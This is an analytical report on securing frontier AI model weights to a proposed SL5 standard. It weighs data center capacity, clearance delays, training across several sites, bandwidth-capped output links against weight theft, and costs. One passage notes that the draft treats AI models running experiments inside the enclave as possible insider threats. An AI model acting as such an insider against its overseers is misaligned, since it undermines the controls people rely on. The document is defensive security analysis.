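| Fairwater Wisconsin (Microsoft) | 2,263 MW | Full size planned for 2028 |
| AWS government regions | Nearly 1,300 MW | Announced |
| SB Energy campus (for OpenAI) | 10,000 MW | Lease announced |

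The last row comes from Deutscher's *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (2026). The lease is weak evidence of how much computing OpenAI will install there or when.

AWS has not published how it divides its 1.3 GW among its six government regions. An even split would give each about 220 MW, roughly a sixth of Colossus 2, but the company may well concentrate more of the capacity in some regions.

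The clearest figure for classified computing comes from Amazon and Nvidia, which said in August 2026 that they planned to install 100,000 AI chips for federal work at Impact Level 6 and above, meaning Secret or higher. They gave no sites or dates. For comparison, AWS plans to add 2 million Nvidia chips across its whole business in 2027 and 2028.

Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 has the computing power of about 1.5 million H100s, an older Nvidia chip. Amazon did not say which chip it will use for the government. If each one matched five H100s, all 100,000 would have a third of Colossus 2's computing power, or about as much as the largest site in the world had in early 2026. That would be enough to train a serious model, but the agencies want the chips for their own work, and AWS may spread them over several sites.

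Keeping up with the largest computing sites could be harder than reaching a given size. Epoch AI found that the record for computing at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that pace, the record would grow about 35-fold in three years, and AWS's system for the NSA took longer than that to go live. Growth will probably slow, since the largest site Epoch AI expects at the start of 2028 is only about two and a half times as large as Colossus 2.

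AWS says it can now add ordinary data center capacity in about a year, down from 30 months, according to EconoTimes' *AWS Reworks Expansion to Add Data Center Capacity in About One Year*. A site built to SCIF standards would also need shielding, guarded entrances and accreditation. A developer that waited for one might have less computing power for training than its rivals for a while, but cloud companies evidently know how to build at this scale.

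### Who could work inside

A researcher at a frontier developer can read a new paper in the morning, download its code, and try the idea on a small model that afternoon. On the air-gapped network that Thiergart and colleagues propose in their SL5 draft, the same researcher would work in a shielded, normally windowless room with no phone, wireless devices or video calls. The downloaded code would stay in a separate staging area until it passed automatic screening, and a person would review anything that looked suspicious.

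If the government insisted on its own clearances, new staff would face a long wait. ClearanceJobs (2026), a news site for people with clearances, reported that contractors' Top Secret clearances took 227 days in the first quarter of fiscal year 2026, counting only the fastest 90 percent of cases. It also reported a newer average of 243 days, but that covers all cases, so the two figures can't be compared to tell whether the process has slowed. At the newer average, a researcher hired on January 1 could start sensitive work around September 1.

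Background investigations have become much quicker. The government's *FY26 Q2 Personnel Vetting QPR* puts the fastest 90 percent of Top Secret investigations at 57 days, the best in over a decade. Most of the remaining delay comes after the investigation, while officials decide whether to grant the clearance. In the newer figures, that decision takes an average of 126 days for a Top Secret case and 117 for a Secret one, so seeking only a Secret clearance would save little of that time.

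Some researchers could not get a clearance at all, because the government normally grants them only to US citizens. Bloomberg Government's *Amazon to Spend $50 Billion to Expand AI Services to US Agencies* (2025) lists employees' nationality among the subjects that the rules for AWS's government facilities cover. Frontier developers do not appear to publish how many of their researchers are citizens, but the available evidence suggests that many are not:

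- About 70 percent of college-educated tech workers in Silicon Valley were born abroad, and non-citizens earn most US doctorates in AI-related fields, according to Lawfare.
- When Meta named the first 11 researchers for its Superintelligence Labs in 2025, all were immigrants and seven came from China, as Metz and Tan (2025), in *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research*, reported.
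- Meta received approval for about 6,300 H-1B visas for skilled foreign workers that year, second only to Amazon, according to The Star (2025), which carried the same article.

Many people born abroad have become citizens, so the first two figures overstate the problem. The visa figure excludes citizens, but it covers all kinds of skilled staff, most of whom would never need access to a model's weights.

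A citizenship rule meant to keep secrets from China could lead some of the researchers it excludes to return there with secrets they already know. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that China's AI industry had become more attractive to researchers who had gone abroad, now that Chinese companies and universities were doing work close to the frontier.

Thiergart and colleagues use private vetting instead of an outright citizenship test. Only people in the highest of five vetting tiers could enter the secure areas without an escort, and they would have to be screened again every 13 months and accept limits on what they do after leaving the company. Anybody who works on the network has to sit in a secure area, so nearly every researcher would need either top-tier clearance or a constant escort who has it. This would make it hard to limit the top tier to a few trusted custodians of the weights.

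Experiments would also slow down. Today, when a training run fails at night, an engineer can log in, look at the machines, and try fixes until one works. Inside a weight enclave, the SL5 draft's innermost network, every fix would first need testing and a signature. If the run uses 100,000 chips that rent for $2 an hour each, waiting six hours for approval would cost $1.2 million.

The draft allows more improvisation outside the enclave, where AI models could write and run experiments in confined machines without a full human review of the code. If AI does most of the research, as Thiergart and colleagues expect at the developers they mainly have in mind, a company might need fewer people to work inside the windowless enclave. That would ease the staffing problem when the models are most worth stealing, but it would also leave more of the work to models that the draft treats as possible insider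 threats.

### Training at more than one site

The SL5 draft limits each weight enclave to one facility and allows no network link between enclaves, but developers use several sites. Epoch AI lists Anthropic as a user of at least six, including New Carlisle and both Colossus sites, and OpenAI as a user of at least five. Not every site trains the same model, but combining them for one large training run would conflict with the rule.

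To train one model at two sites, engineers give each site a copy of the weights and a different share of the data. Each site calculates how the weights should change, and the sites combine their results to update both copies identically before continuing. If the model has a trillion weights at two bytes each, one exchange could involve about 2 terabytes, the size of the model.

In ordinary training, copies of a model exchange updates at every step. If a step takes 30 seconds, a 90-day run has about 260,000 of them. Couriers carrying encrypted drives between enclaves once a day would allow only 90 exchanges. Between exchanges, the two copies would drift apart as each learned from its own data, and combining them might not produce as good a model.

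The boundary would hinder some kinds of training less, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and engineers adjust its weights to favor whatever worked. Producing the attempts can take much of the computing, and a site could keep producing them for a day with a slightly outdated copy of the model. Thiergart and colleagues suggest exchanging data by drive each day for this kind of training, but they call the idea speculative and acknowledge that training across several sites may be infeasible under their rule.

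The drafters chose the one-facility rule because they are not sure that any long-distance connection can withstand a top state attacker, even with two encryption devices in a row. They are asking for evidence on this, so later versions may relax the rule. How much it restricts developers also depends on what counts as one facility. The largest sites are campuses with several buildings, and the draft's provisions for guarded, alarmed cables between buildings suggest that a campus might qualify. If so, a developer could train on a gigawatt or more inside one enclave and would rarely need a second site for the same run.

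Developers also often do not own the data centers they use. Epoch AI lists Anthropic as a user of Colossus 2, which belongs to SpaceXAI, a competitor that trains its own models there. To run an enclave at such a site, Anthropic would first have to agree with the owner on who controls the doors, the guards and the maintenance crews.

### Selling answers through a narrow link

To sell access to a model kept inside the boundary, a developer would have to relax the SL5 draft's ban on outside connections and send answers out through a device that physically limits how much data can pass each second. It is unclear whether any limit could allow enough traffic to serve customers while making theft of the model impractically slow.

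Moving the weights of the same 2-terabyte model out would take about 185 days over a link that carries one megabit (a million bits) a second. It would take 4.4 hours over a one-gigabit link, which is a thousand times faster.

Answers are much smaller. AI models produce text in tokens, short words or pieces of words that average about four bytes each, so the one-megabit link can carry about 31,000 tokens a second. At 50 tokens a second per user, it can serve about 600 people at once. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users. Serving 1 percent of a billion people at once, at the same rate, would require a 16-gigabit link.

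| Speed of outgoing link | Users served at once | Time for the weights to leave |
|---|---|---|
| 1 megabit a second | About 600 | 185 days |
| 100 megabits a second | About 60,000 | 1.9 days |
| 1 gigabit a second | About 600,000 | 4.4 hours |
| 16 gigabits a second | 10 million | 17 minutes |

A faster link helps customers and thieves equally. In this example, the number of users multiplied by the number of seconds a thief needs to copy the weights is always 10 billion. A larger model improves the trade-off, because the thief has more data to move for each customer served. A thief who compresses the weights to a quarter of their size makes it worse. Adding sites doesn't improve it. Ten enclaves with one-megabit links could serve 6,000 people, but a thief who got into all ten could take a tenth of the weights from each and finish in under three weeks.

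RAND's suggested cap for Security Level 4, a yearly total of about 5 percent of the size of the weights, would be much stricter. For this model, it averages around 25,000 bits a second, enough for 16 people.

The times in the table assume that the thief takes over the whole link, which customers would notice immediately. A more careful thief might use 1 percent of it. On the 100-megabit link, the theft would then take 185 days, while the developer served 60,000 people. That might be an acceptable compromise if the developer's monitoring could reliably detect a thief who used more than 1 percent. But Thiergart and colleagues want a physical cap because it still works when monitoring fails, and a compromise that depends on monitoring gives up most of that advantage.

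The developer would not earn much by selling an ordinary chatbot over the slow link. If it charged $50 per million tokens and kept a one-megabit-per-second link busy all year, it would take in about $49 million, a tiny fraction of the cost of a gigawatt site. Selling images would be even less practical, since a one-megabyte image would occupy the link for eight seconds.

A developer could earn far more from work that takes a lot of reasoning but produces a short answer. For example, a model might spend a day working out which candidate molecules a drug company should test, then write a report of 5,000 tokens. The reasoning can stay inside the boundary. A one-megabit-per-second link could carry about 540,000 such reports a day, so sales would be limited by the number of chips or customers rather than by the link. A developer could therefore sell some valuable services from behind a narrow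 link, though not the ones most of its customers use today.

Incoming questions would still have to pass the same screening as any other outside data. A drug company could wait an hour for that, but someone chatting with a model could not. The cap on outgoing data also would not stop a question from manipulating the model, and it limits distillation only by limiting how many answers someone copying the model can collect.

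### Who would pay

The agencies would suffer most of the harm if their own data leaked. They decided how much security they needed and paid for it through the price of the service. Under C2S, the CIA also guaranteed Amazon a minimum payment, which gave the company some assurance before it built anything.

A developer would suffer only part of the harm if its weights were stolen. It might lose customers to a copy, but the damage to national security would fall mostly on other people, so a developer that considered only its own losses would probably spend less on security than the public would want. Competition also discourages strong security. If one company accepts slower research and more expensive data centers and its rivals do not, it may lose its lead, which would leave the most capable model in a less secure data center.

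Nobody appears to have published a cost comparison between a SCIF-grade AI site and an ordinary one. Every 10 percent that security added to the cost of a $50 billion site would come to $5 billion, more than eight times the maximum value of the C2S contract. The industry could raise such sums, but it might not be willing to spend them on security. Amazon alone plans $220 billion in capital spending in 2026, according to *AWS Pours $6B Into New US Data Center* (Haranas, 2026).

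Developers, cloud companies or taxpayers could bear the cost. Making developers pay is the simplest choice, and they could pass the cost on to their customers, but this would probably work only if a law applied to all developers. Even then, foreign competitors would not have this cost. Cloud companies could build secure sites first and recover the money through rent, much as AWS is doing with its $50 billion investment for government customers. They would want long leases before building, because a developer, unlike an agency holding Top Secret files, can legally use a cheaper building.

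The case for public funding is strongest for the part of the protection that benefits the country rather than the company. Under the June 2026 memorandum, the government already offers willing companies help with vetting and physical security, but it does not promise to pay for their data centers. A guaranteed purchase like the one in C2S is a possible model, though $25 million would be negligible at this scale. Paying directly would mean subsidizing some of the world's richest companies, and the government might reasonably want something in return, such as the right to inspect the sites or a say in who works there.

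### A private tenancy in a classified region

AWS Secret Cloud for Industry, which opened on June 30, 2026, is the closest existing example of a company renting space in a classified region for its own work. According to MeriTalk, Levy said contractors get "their own tenancy within the AWS Secret region". Research institutions under the same government security program can also join. Amazon describes each customer's environment as both physically and logically isolated, but does not appear to have explained whether that means separate servers, racks or rooms.

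The attraction for a frontier developer would be speed. Amazon says a contractor can set up a new environment in days instead of the months it takes to buy and install hardware. The region is already staffed and accredited, and customers pay only for what they use. AWS is also offering up to $20 million in credits over three years to help contractors and others move to the region.

However, the service is for classified work, and a developer's weights are not normally classified. Under the usual rules, officials can classify information only if the government owns it, produced it or controls it. A developer could probably use the service for a model it was building under a defense contract. It could put its main commercial model there only if the government changed the terms of the service or took some control of the model. Even then, the service is accredited only up to Secret, well short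 of SL5.

The developer would also share the region, and possibly the supplier's attention, with other tenants. *AWS Built a Classified Cloud for Select Contractors*, published in the newsletter defensehub, argues that companies sharing classified infrastructure face a different kind of exposure than a government agency does when it uses AWS servers. It calls for the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency to publish explicit standards for such sharing, and points out that the case for the service so far rests on one customer's account of one move. Northrop Grumman's experience also reveals little about whether the region could support a training run, which needs tens of thousands of AI chips working together.

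This kind of tenancy therefore suits a developer's government work, but it would do little for the models the developer trains and sells elsewhere.

### A separate enclave for the most sensitive models

A developer could instead build or rent a separate site for a few models and keep the rest of its business where it is. Cloud companies have begun to sell something similar. Amazon offers "AI Factories", dedicated AI infrastructure that it says will support work at every classification level. It also plans with the Saudi company HUMAIN to install up to 150,000 AI chips in a purpose-built data center. Neither includes the weight enclaves or limits on outgoing data in the SL5 draft, but they suggest that a single customer can order a dedicated site large enough for serious training.

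The best model to train at such a site is an internal research model that no customer uses. The developer could keep its international workforce on other projects and test the new way of working on a limited scale. A government that wanted to help would also have a clearer and cheaper task, because it could provide vetting and inspections for one site without paying to rebuild a whole company.

The main difficulty is getting anything of commercial value out of the boundary. Developers often use a strong model to write training material for the cheaper ones they sell. If the protected model wrote a trillion tokens for this purpose, they would take up about 4 terabytes and take around 370 days to send through a one-megabit-per-second link. Staff could carry them out on a drive, but a drive that large could hold the entire 2-terabyte model twice. Inspectors would have to be certain that the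 drive contained only text, and that nobody had hidden pieces of the weights in that text.

Research results pose the same problem on a smaller scale. If the protected model produces a better training method, the developer will want to use it in its commercial models, but doing so will reveal it to people outside the enclave. The developer would have to decide which discoveries to use and which to keep secret, under constant commercial pressure to use them.

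A separate enclave is still the most practical of the three arrangements. The developer gives up speed and convenience on the work where a theft would do the most harm, but the products that fund that work are unaffected.

### All training inside

The most thorough arrangement would put every large training run behind the boundary, so unfinished versions, failed experiments and saved copies would be inside from the start. Companies do not always know how capable a model is until they have trained it, and under this arrangement the developer would not have to predict which models will be dangerous. An intruder would also find it harder to tamper with a model during training, when a change might be easiest to hide.

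But this arrangement would face every obstacle in full. The developer would need several gigawatts of secure capacity within a few years, at sites it may not own. Most of its research staff would have to pass vetting and work without the internet, and those who failed or refused would probably leave for a competitor. Each experiment would take longer. If a developer had tried this with government clearances in 2026, its Top Secret applicants would have waited more than seven months on average, while the record for computing power at a single site was doubling every seven months.

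The benefit of training behind such a boundary would shrink whenever the developer released a model and put copies in commercial data centers to serve hundreds of millions of people. The boundary would then protect only the company's research methods and its next model. That could be worth the cost if most of the developer's value lies in the next model. A developer that depends on selling each new model quickly would be paying for the most expensive security in the industry to protect each model only for the short time before its release.
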